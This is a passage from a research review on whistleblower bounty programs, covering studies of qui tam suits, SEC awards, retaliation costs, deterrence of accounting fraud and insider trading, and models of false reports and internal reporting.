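Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, had far more cases to work with: 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012. They used three appeals court rulings, each of which made suits more valuable in one region of the country:

- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in suits it had declined to join.
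- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

The researchers compared the change in each affected region with the change elsewhere over the same period, to exclude the effect of national trends such as growing publicity about whistleblowing. After the rulings, the affected courts received 6.9% more suits. The average district court received only 2.9 suits a year, so the increase was roughly one extra suit per district every four or five years.

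The extra suits do not seem to have been weak. The Justice Department investigated suits in the affected courts for 36.5% longer on average and backed a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in a settlement.

The study measures the effect of making an existing bounty more generous, since whistleblowers could already collect a share before the rulings. Introducing a bounty where there was none could have a much larger effect. It is also unclear whose behavior changed. Few nurses or billing clerks follow appeals court decisions, but False Claims Act lawyers do, and larger expected recoveries would have made them willing to take on more clients. An employee who finds a lawyer more easily is still responding to the money, though indirectly. The researchers found no drop in suits at other courts, which suggests that whistleblowers were not just moving their suits to courts with more favorable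 rulings.

### What whistleblowers lose

The same study gives the best available figures on retaliation. Of 897 employees who had first complained inside the company, 37% said in their suits that the company then fired them. Another 16% reported harassment, 10% threats and 6% a demotion, while 7% said they quit. Only about 20% reported no retaliation. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, from suits in which they had reasons to make the company look bad.

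The whistleblowers' later careers went better than stories of ruined whistleblowers suggest. The researchers found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers from public companies, who had a new job after 1.1 years on average. The new job was at least as good as the old one in 52% of cases and worse in 10%. Another 21% became self-employed, and the remaining profiles did not give enough detail to tell. But people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a professional profile online, so outcomes for whistleblowers as a whole were probably worse than these figures.

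Dey and colleagues also compared 86 of these whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and rank. The whistleblowers' income was up to 8.6% lower afterward, or about $6,500 a year, and the gap was still there ten years later. The researchers could not see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of each person's neighborhood. They found no increase in divorces, traffic violations or criminal records, and had no data on depression or anxiety.

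Against this loss they set an expected reward of about $140,000:

**18.5% chance of a settlement × $3.8 million average settlement × 20% share ≈ $140,000**

The average wait was four years, so discounted at 5% a year, the expected reward was worth about $116,000 on the day the whistleblower filed. This would cover many years of lower income, so on average a qui tam suit seems to have left whistleblowers better off financially. But more than four out of five suits did not settle, so most whistleblowers bore the losses and received nothing. The average is also very uncertain. In the smaller group of suits for which the researchers had court documents, settlements averaged about $17 million for ordinary employees, which would make the expected reward several times larger.

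Senior employees have more pay to lose by reporting. Dey and colleagues suggest that the expected reward may be too small to persuade upper managers, who filed only about 4% of the suits by employees. This is a problem for a program aimed at accounting fraud, because senior finance staff often know the most about false accounts.

### Making it cheaper or less pointless to report

A government can also encourage employees to report by reducing what they stand to lose. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which make being fired less damaging. After the increases, employees sent regulators more complaints about workplace safety, and regulators found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear of dismissal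 had been keeping people quiet. Nobody paid these employees for complaining, so the study shows that reducing what employees stand to lose can bring them forward without a bounty.

The laboratory experiment in *Whistleblower Protection*, by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, also found that protecting participants against retaliation led to more reports of misbehavior, though some of the extra reports were unfounded.

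The third way is to convince employees that a report will achieve something. In Sinja Leonelli's 2023 survey of almost 4,000 employees, about half thought regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies, and 59% believed their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. An employee who believes both will see almost no chance of a sanction and expect to lose a lot by reporting, whatever the law promises.

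*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) tested whether publicity changes such beliefs. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued a press release about a violation only if the penalty was above a set amount. The researchers therefore compared counties where a penalty was large enough for a press release with counties in the same state where it was not. They used 554 press releases from 2003 to 2023 and a database of more than a million tips.

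After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%. Most of the increase followed press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program, and tips rose only when news outlets covered the story. The increase was also concentrated in states with strong unions, where workers have less to fear from their employers. It lasted about six months. In total, the 554 press releases produced about 400 extra tips.

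A safety complaint is easier to make than a report of accounting fraud, since a missing guardrail is easy to see and the worker could be hurt. But the result still makes the SEC's figures harder to interpret. When the SEC announces a $279 million award, it advertises the money, but it also tells employees that the program exists and that the SEC acts on tips. If tips then rise, nobody can say how much of the increase the money caused, so the growth in tips since 2012 is weak evidence about the effect of bounties.

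### Can companies pay for silence?

Companies can also give employees a financial reason to stay silent. A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, so its value rises with the share price. Suppose the clerk has options to buy 2,000 shares at $20 each, and the shares trade at $30. Her options are worth $20,000. If news of the fraud cuts the share price by 20%, the average fall that Dyck and colleagues found, the price drops to $24 and her options are worth $8,000. Reporting the fraud would then cost her $12,000 even if nobody retaliated.

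*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined 663 companies that shareholders had sued over financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011, looking for signs that companies use options this way. According to Fortune (2017), these companies granted ordinary employees 14% more options during the misreporting than companies that had not been accused, and cut their grants by 32% once it ended. Companies with no whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those exposed by an insider.

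Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers worked, said companies were giving employees "far superior incentives to remain quiet" (Athens CEO, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few*, 2016). The study's sample ends in 2011, the year the SEC program opened, so it can't support a comparison with SEC awards.

It may not show that companies intended to buy silence either. In a published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and asked for research to rule out other explanations. A company with an inflated share price might find options a cheap way to pay people, and stop granting them when the price collapses. Grants would then rise and fall with the fraud even if no manager had thought about whistleblowers. Whatever the company's reasons, employees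 with many options would still have more to lose by reporting.

### Does payment weaken moral motives?

So far, the inequality adds money and moral satisfaction as separate amounts. Crowding out is the idea that offering money reduces the moral satisfaction. An employee who would have been proud to report a fraud for free may feel less proud if reporting looks like a way to get rich. Other people may also see her as a greedy informer instead of a hero.

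If this happens, small bounties are the most likely to discourage reporting. Suppose the clerk's moral satisfaction is worth $65,000 to her, enough to outweigh her $60,000 of expected losses. The law then offers a bounty worth $5,000 to her, but the offer lowers her moral satisfaction by $15,000. The total falls to $55,000, so she keeps quiet. If the bounty were worth $47,000, the total would be $97,000 and she would report despite the crowding out.

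In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested the idea in a laboratory with 471 participants. Some participants formed "firms" of one manager and two employees, and six others in each session played members of the public. The manager could break the law to increase the firm's earnings, which benefited the employees but cost each member of the public $1. Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7.

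The researchers varied three things:

- whether a whistleblower received a $5 reward, which turned the $2.50 cost into a $2.50 gain;
- whether members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face;
- whether members of the public knew that the manager's lawbreaking had cost them money.

Rewards made employees significantly more likely to report and did not substantially weaken their wish for approval. When employees expected the public to judge them, they were more likely to report if the public knew about the harm and less likely if it did not. This matters for accounting fraud because victims may not realize for years that they have lost anything.

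Butler and colleagues summarize two other experiments in which rewards also increased reporting. Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that even modest rewards made people more likely to report a player who had gained at others' expense. Breuer (2013) found that rewards strongly increased reports of tax evasion, with little sign of crowding out.

The main contrary evidence comes from Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010), who described workplace misconduct to more than 2,000 employees and asked what they would do. In some scenarios, offering money made employees less likely to say they would report. The conflict with the laboratory results may come from the difference in methods. People answering a hypothetical question lose nothing by turning down money, and may like to think they would. Participants in laboratory experiments give up real money if they turn it down, though only a few dollars.

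Neither method reproduces the real decision very well. In their experiment, Butler and colleagues carried out the decision of one randomly chosen employee in each firm and paid participants for one randomly chosen stage of the session. Any reward came at the end of a session that lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and no one could lose a career. The experiment is a good test of whether payment spoils moral motives, but it provides little evidence about how people respond to a small chance of a large award five years away. The field evidence covers that situation better. If payment strongly crowded out moral motives, the rulings that made qui tam suits more valuable should have had little effect on the number of suits or reduced it, but the number rose.

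Very large rewards might backfire for a different reason. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a model by Zheng and Nan in which a manager discovers a defect and must decide whether to tell a worker who could fix it. If the reward for reporting is too tempting, the manager has a reason to tell nobody, and the worker then has nothing to report. The result is theoretical, and it applies better to safety defects that a manager finds first than to fraudulent invoices that a clerk has typed.

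### What whistleblowers say about their motives

Whistleblowers seldom say they reported fraud for the money. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had brought qui tam suits over fraud by pharmaceutical companies. They most often cited integrity, justice and altruism as their motives and said the bounty had not motivated them. Nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company. Only a few had set out to file a suit, and most of the others filed because of how the company responded.

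The interviewees also described heavy losses, including stress-related illness and damage to their careers. All of them had won a share of a settlement, but most thought the money was small for the years and trouble their cases had taken. Their accounts are darker than the public records that Dey and colleagues searched, probably because such records don't show stress or a sense of having wasted years. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known cases. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in them had an apparent moral motive and 27% a financial one, though few could have claimed a reward.

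People have reason to play down money when they explain themselves to a researcher, but even if their accounts are true, the bounty can still have mattered. The clerk whose moral satisfaction is worth $50,000 would truthfully say that she reported because the fraud was wrong, yet without a bounty she would have kept quiet because she could not afford to lose $60,000. For someone like her, the award is more insurance than motive, and it is poor insurance if it comes five years after she loses her job or never comes at all.

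## Do bounties deter fraud and strengthen enforcement?

Bounties probably deter some accounting fraud, but nobody can count frauds directly, so the evidence comes from warning signs in companies' accounts. The main study estimates that the SEC program reduced the likelihood of fraud by 12% to 22%. Cases involving a whistleblower also end in larger penalties and longer prison terms, though this may be partly because employees are more likely to report the worst frauds.

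A bounty could deter fraud or strengthen enforcement without doing both. It could also uncover frauds that the SEC would otherwise have missed, which makes deterrence harder to measure.

### Why counting cases does not reveal deterrence

As in the Andersen study, the share of companies caught is the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance of detection. A successful bounty reduces fraud but raises the chance of detection, so the share caught can stay the same. The first row of the table uses Dyck and colleagues' estimates, and the changes in the other rows are invented.

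| Effect of the bounty | Committing fraud | Chance of detection | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 33% | 3.3% |
| Better detection only | 10% | 41% | 4.1% |
| Deterrence only | 8% | 33% | 2.6% |
| Both | 8% | 41% | 3.3% |

In the last row, the bounty has prevented a fifth of all fraud, yet the SEC catches as many companies as before. *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud* (Lee, 2017) concludes from this that a study of deterrence needs a measure of fraud that does not depend on detection.

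### Penalties, prison terms and speed

The effect on enforcement is easier to study, because researchers can look up how each case ended. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared SEC and Justice Department cases with and without a whistleblower since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They identified most of the whistleblowers from 934 retaliation complaints made under the Act between 2002 and 2010, which they obtained through a freedom of information request. These complaints go to OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, which has to pass the allegations to the SEC.

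According to CFO, the study covered 658 cases, and 22.5% of them involved a whistleblower. In those cases the government was 8.5% more likely to impose a financial penalty on the company and 6.6% more likely to impose criminal sanctions on employees. The punishments were also much heavier, as ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reported:

| Average predicted punishment | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
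|---|---|---|
| Company penalty | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

Regulators also began proceedings sooner in cases with a whistleblower. But if the whistleblower came forward only after an inquiry had started, the proceedings tended to last longer, perhaps because investigators had more to look into.

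The researchers advised caution about the sizes in the table because a few enormous cases can dominate an average, as they do with SEC awards. The estimates also changed a lot between versions. An earlier draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), covered 1,133 cases going back to 1978 and found that a whistleblower's involvement added $77 million to the average company's penalty. In the published version, the difference is about $22 million.

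The study provides little support for the idea that whistleblowers usually start the case. Of the 148 whistleblowers' complaints, 135 came after the first known inquiry by a regulator. But the study probably undercounts whistleblowers who started a case, because it generally dated each report by the complaint to OSHA. Suppose the clerk with the fake invoices writes to the SEC in January, the SEC opens an inquiry in March, the company fires her in May, and she complains to OSHA in June. The study would date her report three months after the inquiry it caused.

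### Do whistleblowers make cases stronger, or choose strong cases?

The clerk might overlook one backdated invoice but report 2,000 fake ones. The SEC would punish the larger fraud more heavily even if she kept quiet, so simply comparing penalties in cases with and without whistleblowers would overstate the effect of her report.

Call and colleagues tried to remove this bias by comparing cases with similar features, such as the length of the violation, the fall in the share price when it came to light, and whether the company had cooperated. The differences in punishment remained. In the 2015 draft, they also gave extra weight to cases without a whistleblower that closely resembled those with one, and still attributed 27.5% of all the penalties in their sample to whistleblowers' involvement.

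These methods can adjust only for features that researchers can observe. A folder of incriminating emails makes an employee more willing to come forward and a prosecutor more likely to win, but it doesn't appear in a database of enforcement cases.

The length of a case could also distort the results. The draft counted a complaint if the employee made it at any time between the start of the violation and the end of the proceedings. Employees have far more time to complain in a case that lasts six years than in one that settles in six months, and long cases are often the big ones. Whistleblowers and heavy penalties could therefore appear together even if the whistleblowers contributed nothing.

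Even so, whistleblowers probably make a difference, since an employee who can explain a ledger can save investigators months of work. The study shows less about bounties, because the employees who complained to OSHA between 2002 and 2010 could not expect an SEC award for reporting accounting fraud. A bounty might bring forward people with equally good evidence, or people who had stayed silent because their evidence was weak.

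### Berger and Lee's test of deterrence

Berger and Lee published the main study of deterrence, *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, in 2022. They measured fraud risk with the F-score, a formula that other researchers had built by studying companies the SEC caught misstating their accounts. It uses figures such as growth in unpaid customer bills and inventory, changes in profitability, and whether the company has been raising money. A score of 1 means average risk. The clerk's 20 fake invoices would tend to raise her company's score, because they record sales that no customer ever pays for.

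Because the SEC program started everywhere at once, Berger and Lee had no obvious group for comparison. They found one through state pension funds:

1. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims laws that covered fraud in general. If a state's pension fund owned shares in a company that falsified its accounts, the company had arguably defrauded the state. An employee could then seek a bounty under that state's law, wherever the company was based.
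2. Companies with such a fund among their shareholders were already exposed to a bounty before Dodd-Frank.
3. Companies without one became newly exposed when the SEC program opened in 2011.
4. The researchers calculated how much the F-scores in each group changed between the years before the program and the years after it, using data from 2008 to 2014.
5. They subtracted the change among the already exposed companies from the change among the newly exposed ones.

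Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose the average score falls from 1.00 to 0.80 at newly exposed companies and from 1.00 to 0.95 at the others (invented numbers). The recovery from the financial crisis and the rest of Dodd-Frank presumably affected both groups, so economists attribute 0.05 of the drop at newly exposed companies to those influences. The remaining 0.15 is the estimated effect of the bounty.

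The newly exposed companies' scores fell by 12% to 22% relative to the others, depending on the statistical model. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* reports a sample of more than 1,800 companies and no significant effect on the fees they paid their auditors. The method may understate the SEC program's full effect, because the program could also have deterred managers who already faced a state bounty.

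Berger and Lee also found that companies' F-scores fell by 11.5% when they first became exposed to the state laws, and fell more where the laws offered whistleblowers more money. This is some of the best evidence that the payment itself deters fraud, since publicity about whistleblowing or protection from retaliation would not obviously produce the same pattern.

### How well does the result hold up?

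Lee's dissertation, an earlier version of the research, describes the checks in detail. Its test of the SEC program used 882 companies that were already exposed and 223 that were newly exposed, and it found a smaller effect of about 7%. Its test of the state laws also found a 7% fall. Lee considered several other explanations:

- **Pension funds might choose companies whose scores were about to fall anyway.** Lee repeated the state test using only companies that a pension fund already owned, so that the remaining changes came from states passing laws. The effect was slightly larger, at 9%.
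- **Something else about state funds or false claims laws might be responsible.** Eleven states had laws that covered only fraud against Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Those laws offered no bounty for accounting fraud, and Lee found no significant effect from exposure to them.
- **Managers might have become cautious about business in general.** A company that takes fewer risks and grows more slowly can also have a lower F-score. But sales growth did not fall after companies became exposed to a state bounty.
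- **The two groups might have been on different paths already.** Before exposure to the state laws, their scores moved roughly in parallel.

About 80% of the fall in the state test came from unpaid customer bills and "soft" assets, meaning assets other than cash, property and equipment. Managers have a lot of room to exaggerate these, so the pattern is what you would expect if they had become more honest.

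The Medicaid check in the state test is weaker evidence than it appears because it used only 372 companies, a sample small enough that it could easily miss a real effect. The estimated effect was about half as large as that of the general laws.

It is also unclear how many managers knew they were exposed. An executive would have had to notice that, say, California's pension fund had bought shares and understand what California's false claims law then allowed an employee to do. If this awareness mattered, the effect should have been stronger where the funds owned more of the company. Lee expected this but did not find it, and inferred that exposure matters more than the size of the holding. The holdings could also have been a poor measure of the threat managers felt.

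The F-score is an imprecise measure of fraud. Across all companies, the average chance of the kind of misstatement it predicts was 0.37%. Companies that the SEC caught had an average score of 1.9 while they were misstating their accounts, which corresponds to a chance of only about 0.7%. A 7% fall from the average lowers the chance from 0.37% to about 0.34%. Aggressive but legal accounting can also raise the score, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to fraud.

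Because the formula came from companies that the SEC had caught, it might predict detected fraud better than hidden fraud. Lee reasonably replied that if the score tracks detected fraud, and detected fraud fell while the chance of detection rose, then total fraud must have fallen by even more. This argument works as long as the formula still describes how companies cheat. A manager who switches from booking fake sales to hiding debts could lower the company's score while committing just as much fraud.

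Berger and Lee combined the midpoint of their estimates, 17%, with an earlier version of Dyck and colleagues' figures. They estimated that the bounty stops 1.9% of large public companies from committing fraud and saves investors 0.29% of the value of all shares each year, or about $46 billion at 2004 share prices.

This is a large extrapolation, because it assumes that a 17% drop in the F-score means 17% less fraud and that every large company responded as the newly exposed ones did. But the program would be worth its awards, which have averaged about $160 million a year, even if its deterrence were worth far less than $46 billion. Preventing one medium-sized accounting fraud a year could cover the awards.

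### Aggressive accounting after Dodd-Frank

Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu reached a similar conclusion by studying accruals, which are amounts that a company records before the cash changes hands. Unusually large accruals can be a sign that managers are recording sales too early or moving expenses between years. In *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), they reported on a large sample of US public companies from 2006 to 2014. Abnormal accruals were about 11% lower after the SEC program began, and a separate measure of the probability of fraud also fell.

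A simple before-and-after comparison would be weak, since the earlier period included the financial crisis. Wiedman and Zhu therefore added three other comparisons:

- Abnormal accruals did not fall significantly at healthcare companies, whose employees could already seek bounties under the False Claims Act.
- They fell more at US companies than at Canadian ones.
- Among 224 companies with ratings of their internal reporting programs, they fell more where those programs were poor.

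The healthcare result would be more convincing if it showed that healthcare companies had improved significantly less than the rest. There are fewer healthcare companies, so a fall of the same size among them could fail to reach statistical significance. The comparison of internal programs is stronger evidence. Employees have more reason to go to the SEC when no one inside the company will listen, so managers at companies with weak internal programs had the most to fear from the new bounty.

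*The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program* (Wiedman and Zhu, 2023) found that the reductions remained after accounting for other parts of Dodd-Frank and for economic trends. It attributed them to better internal whistleblower programs and more capable audit committee members. If that is right, the bounty reduced fraud partly by making companies listen to their own employees, and many of the people responsible for that improvement never contacted the SEC.

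### What happens after an accusation?

A company may also behave better after an employee has accused it. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing*, found that companies reduced financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance after an allegation, compared with similar companies that had not faced one. The improvement lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation. The sample was 317 public companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*.

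Wilde thinks that a complaint warns managers to expect closer attention from the SEC and other regulators. The companies may instead have been at an unusual point when the employee complained. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010) showed in *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* that, compared with others, companies facing such allegations tended to be large and growing, with weak oversight and recent layoffs. Growth at such companies often slows in later years, and their accounts may then look less aggressive whether or not anyone complained. Comparing them with similar companies reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because Wilde could not choose at random which companies faced a complaint.

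As in the study of penalties, these employees had no prospect of an SEC award when they reported. A bounty would produce the same kind of improvement only if it led employees to make more accusations, and only at the companies they accused.

### Insider trading

In the dissertation *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, Raleigh (2020) asked whether company directors and executives profited less from trading their own companies' shares after Dodd-Frank. Such trades are often legal, but unusually high profits suggest that an insider knew something the public didn't.

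Raleigh compared insiders at companies that had more to fear from whistleblowers with insiders elsewhere. In the main test, the companies with more to fear were those that had lobbied against the bounty. Earlier research had found that these companies had weaker internal reporting systems, and that their share prices rose on news that made the bounty more likely, which suggests investors thought they needed watching. Raleigh measured the profit on each insider purchase over the following 180 days, adjusted for general market movements.

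| Companies with more to fear | Relative fall in insiders' profit, percentage points per day |
|---|---|
| Lobbied against the bounty | 0.06 |
| Belonged to an industry with substantial lobbying | 0.10 |
| Had a weak internal reporting program | 0.03 |
| Shares did unusually well when the program passed | 0.06 |
| Lobbied and had a weak internal program | 0.08 |
| Lobbied and had a strong internal program | No significant fall |

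A fall of 0.06 points a day is large. On a $100,000 purchase, it adds up to between $7,000 and $11,000 over the 180 days, depending on whether weekends and holidays count.

Insiders often sell shares for innocent reasons, such as buying a house, so Raleigh looked only at sales in the 20 trading days before bad news. After Dodd-Frank, insiders at the more exposed companies sold less before disappointing earnings announcements and before mergers that investors disliked. The published version, Raleigh (2023), reports the same pattern for purchases and sales.

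Lower profits do not prove that fewer people broke the law, because many of the trades were legal. Insiders could also have become better at avoiding detection. Raleigh cites a study by Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, which found that traders whom the SEC prosecuted changed the timing of their trades after Dodd-Frank and were less likely to place large ones.

Earlier attempts to deter insider trading had mixed results. According to Raleigh's review, court rulings in the 1960s reduced insiders' profits only briefly, if at all, and tougher penalties in the 1980s had no visible effect. After a 1988 law created the SEC's first bounty, insiders sold less before bad earnings news. But the same law raised the maximum fines and prison terms, which are a more likely cause than the bounty because it paid almost nobody.

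### Direct evidence from Medicare

Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, keeps records of the claims it pays, so researchers can observe spending directly instead of inferring fraud from a score. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud* (Leder-Luis, 2023) matched several successful qui tam suits with large samples of these claims and estimated that suits with settlements totaling $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion through deterrence.

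The savings are the most direct evidence that whistleblowers' cases can prevent fraud as well as punish it. But Leder-Luis studied successful suits, and most qui tam suits fail, so the ten-to-one ratio would not apply to the average suit. The savings are also due to the bounty only if the government would not have found the same frauds itself. Accounting fraud may be harder to deter this way, because a suit over one medical billing trick warns every other provider who uses it, while each company can falsify its accounts differently.

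### What else changed after 2010?

The studies by Berger and Lee, Wiedman and Zhu, and Raleigh all rely on changes around the same date, so other events at that time could have affected their results. The economy was recovering from the financial crisis, and Dodd-Frank contained many other reforms, including a regular shareholder vote on executives' pay. An ideal experiment would have offered the bounty at randomly chosen companies. The staggered state laws come closest to that, but most companies in Lee's state test became exposed to those laws because a pension fund bought their shares, which was not random.

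The studies' agreement is more persuasive because they have different weaknesses. Something unusual about state pension funds could distort Berger and Lee's result, but it would not explain why US companies improved more than Canadian ones. A difference between the US and Canadian economies would not explain why the biggest improvements came at US companies with poor internal programs.

It is harder to explain why accounts became less aggressive when so few people had received awards. The accounting studies end in 2014, and the SEC had given awards to only 22 people by September 2015. Either managers reacted mainly to the existence of the program and to warnings from their lawyers, or something other than the bounty made their accounts less aggressive. The much larger awards since then could have strengthened the effect, but the studies don't cover those years.

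The small awards of 2025 are not a clean test of whether smaller bounties lead to more fraud, because the SEC was also bringing fewer cases, which would make fraud less risky even if bounties had stayed as generous as before. Most companies will not publish their accounts for 2026 until early 2027, so a researcher using F-scores has only one full year to examine. A manager tempted to book fake sales today also has to guess what the SEC will pay whistleblowers several years from now, when any award for reporting those sales would be made.

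## What harm can bounties do?

American bounty programs have produced few known cases of the worst harms critics predict, such as employees inventing frauds or luring colleagues into them. More ordinary harms are better established. Regulators have to read thousands of useless tips, and managers may become more guarded with their staff. Whether bounties draw employees away from their companies' own hotlines is still disputed, partly because the SEC has stopped publishing the most relevant figures.

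### False reports

Bounties might reward employees for false reports as well as true ones. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) models this problem with one employer and one employee. The employer decides whether to break the law. The employee can report a real violation or invent one, but reporting harms them personally, such as through lost friends or worse job prospects. An invented report sometimes succeeds because the employee knows the company well enough to make it convincing.

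A simplified version of the model uses these variables:

- *g* is the employer's gain from breaking the law, and *S* is the sanction.
- *p* is the chance that a true report succeeds, and *q* is the smaller chance that a false one does.
- *R* is the reward for a successful report.
- The employee's personal cost is equally likely to be any amount between zero and *C*, and the employer does not know what it is.

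An employee without scruples reports a real violation if *pR* is more than the personal cost, which has a probability of *pR/C*. The same employee invents a violation if *qR* is more than the cost, which has a probability of *qR/C*. The employer's chance of a sanction is therefore *p²R/C* if it breaks the law and *q²R/C* if it obeys. It obeys if the difference, multiplied by *S*, is at least as large as *g*. The smallest reward that achieves this is:

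**R = (g ÷ S) × C ÷ (p² − q²)**

The first row of the table assumes a gain of $2 million, a sanction of $10 million, a personal cost of up to $1 million, and success rates of 50% for true reports and 5% for false ones. Each other row changes one of these invented numbers.

| Change | Smallest reward that deters the employer |
|---|---|
| None | $0.8 million |
| Gain doubles to $4 million | $1.6 million |
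| Maximum personal cost doubles to $2 million | $1.6 million |
| True reports succeed 30% of the time | $2.3 million |
| False reports succeed 30% of the time | $1.25 million |
| False reports succeed 40% of the time | No reward is enough |

The reward has to rise with the employer's gain because deterring a more tempting crime requires a higher risk of punishment. It also has to rise with the harm employees suffer for reporting, or fewer would come forward.

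False reports weaken deterrence because they get honest employers punished too. In the fifth row, an employer that breaks the law has a 31% chance of a sanction, but one that obeys still has an 11% chance, so obeying the law protects it less. In the last row, a reward of $2 million is already enough to get every employee to report a real violation, so a larger reward only adds false reports.

Givati's full model gives the same pattern. As the personal harm from reporting or the risk of false reports rises, the best reward rises at first, but past some point the government does better to offer nothing and tolerate the violation. If false reports rarely succeed, rewards are a better tool than extra investigators, because a reward only moves money from one person to another, while an investigation uses up time that society could put to other work.

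Givati (2017) concluded in *Of Snitches and Riches* that the SEC and the tax authority may need to offer larger rewards for reports of minor violations than for reports of serious ones. The law punishes minor violations lightly, so only a high chance of being reported will deter them. But the SEC's awards are a percentage of the sanction, so a small sanction means a small award. Givati complained that none of the SEC's criteria matched the factors in his model, which is a little unfair because the SEC makes some allowance for hardship.

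Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, studied what happens when a whistleblower who loses a case can then be tried for perjury or defamation. They found that larger rewards need to come with tougher penalties for lying.

The effect of bounties also depends on how much proof courts require. If they require too much, true reports fail and employees stop making them, and if they require too little, employees report innocent and guilty companies alike. In both cases, companies have little reason to obey the law. More accurate courts reduce both problems, so Buccirossi and colleagues think rewards are a poor fit for countries with weak legal institutions.

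### How often do false reports succeed?

Beri and Baker point out that the number of bad tips matters much less for deterrence than the number that lead to punishment. SEC tipsters who want an award swear that their information is true and get paid only if the agency wins a case. In *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes*, a doctoral thesis on reward programs, Nyreröd knew of no whistleblower who had obtained a reward with fabricated evidence. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a successful fabrication would go undetected.

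A related fear is that lawyers will file many weak claims in the hope that a few pay off. David Kwok studied law firms that bring qui tam suits and found, according to Nyreröd, that the Justice Department joined about 24% of firms' first cases and more than 35% of their fifth. Firms seem to have become better at choosing cases as they filed more, although those that reached a fifth case may have been better from the start.

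According to the SEC Office of the Whistleblower, the SEC can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards. The power applies to award claims, so it does not stop a person who sends thousands of useless tips but never claims an award.

### Do employees bypass their companies?

While the SEC was writing its rules in 2010 and 2011, business groups wanted it to require employees to report inside the company first. Companies had built hotlines and compliance departments after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and they argued that employees would skip them for the chance of a huge award. A company that hears about a problem early can fix it in days, while an SEC investigation can take years. The SEC refused to require internal reporting, and offered the 120-day grace period to encourage it instead.

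Some of these companies had their own reasons to object. Research by Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman, cited by Buccirossi and colleagues, found that the opposition came mostly from companies with doubtful corporate governance. Their argument may still be good, and it deserves an answer.

Internal hotlines seem to be useful. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied reports collected by NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other businesses. Companies with more internal reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. Many reports may therefore mean that employees trust the hotline, rather than that the company is unusually corrupt. But the study did not test whether the SEC's bounty reduced internal reporting.

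The best-known evidence on whether bounties discourage internal reporting is the SEC's figure for 2021. More than 75% of insiders who received awards had first reported internally or believed that their superiors knew of the problem. But the figure leaves out everyone who did not receive an award, and there is no figure from before the program for comparison.

People also report outside their organisation without any prospect of money. In Beri and Baker's 30 well-known cases, half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, though only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. By their last report, at least 83% had reported externally.

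In theory, a bounty can either increase or decrease internal reporting. Iwasaki (2025) modeled an employee who learns about a crime early enough for the company to stop it. In the model, as the external reward grows from zero, internal reporting first becomes more common, then less common, and finally disappears.

Internal reporting probably rises at first because a small bounty makes the employee's threat to go to the authorities believable. If the company backs down, the employee loses the chance of an award but avoids the pain of becoming a whistleblower. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* explains that this trade is worthwhile for people who find it easy to speak up at work. Once the award is large enough, most employees are unwilling to give it up, so they say nothing until they can report the crime outside the company.

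The model cannot determine where the SEC's awards fall on this curve; that requires data. Wiedman and Zhu found that companies improved their internal programs after Dodd-Frank, which suggests that the bounty has not reached the harmful part. The huge awards that make headlines could be further along, but an employee has little chance of getting one.

Requiring employees to report internally would create another danger. Buccirossi and colleagues show that if top managers are involved in a fraud, an internal report gives them a chance to buy the employee's silence before the authorities hear about it. A hotline would help the clerk with the 20 fake invoices much less if the culprit were the chief executive rather than her supervisor.

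### Waiting for a fraud to grow

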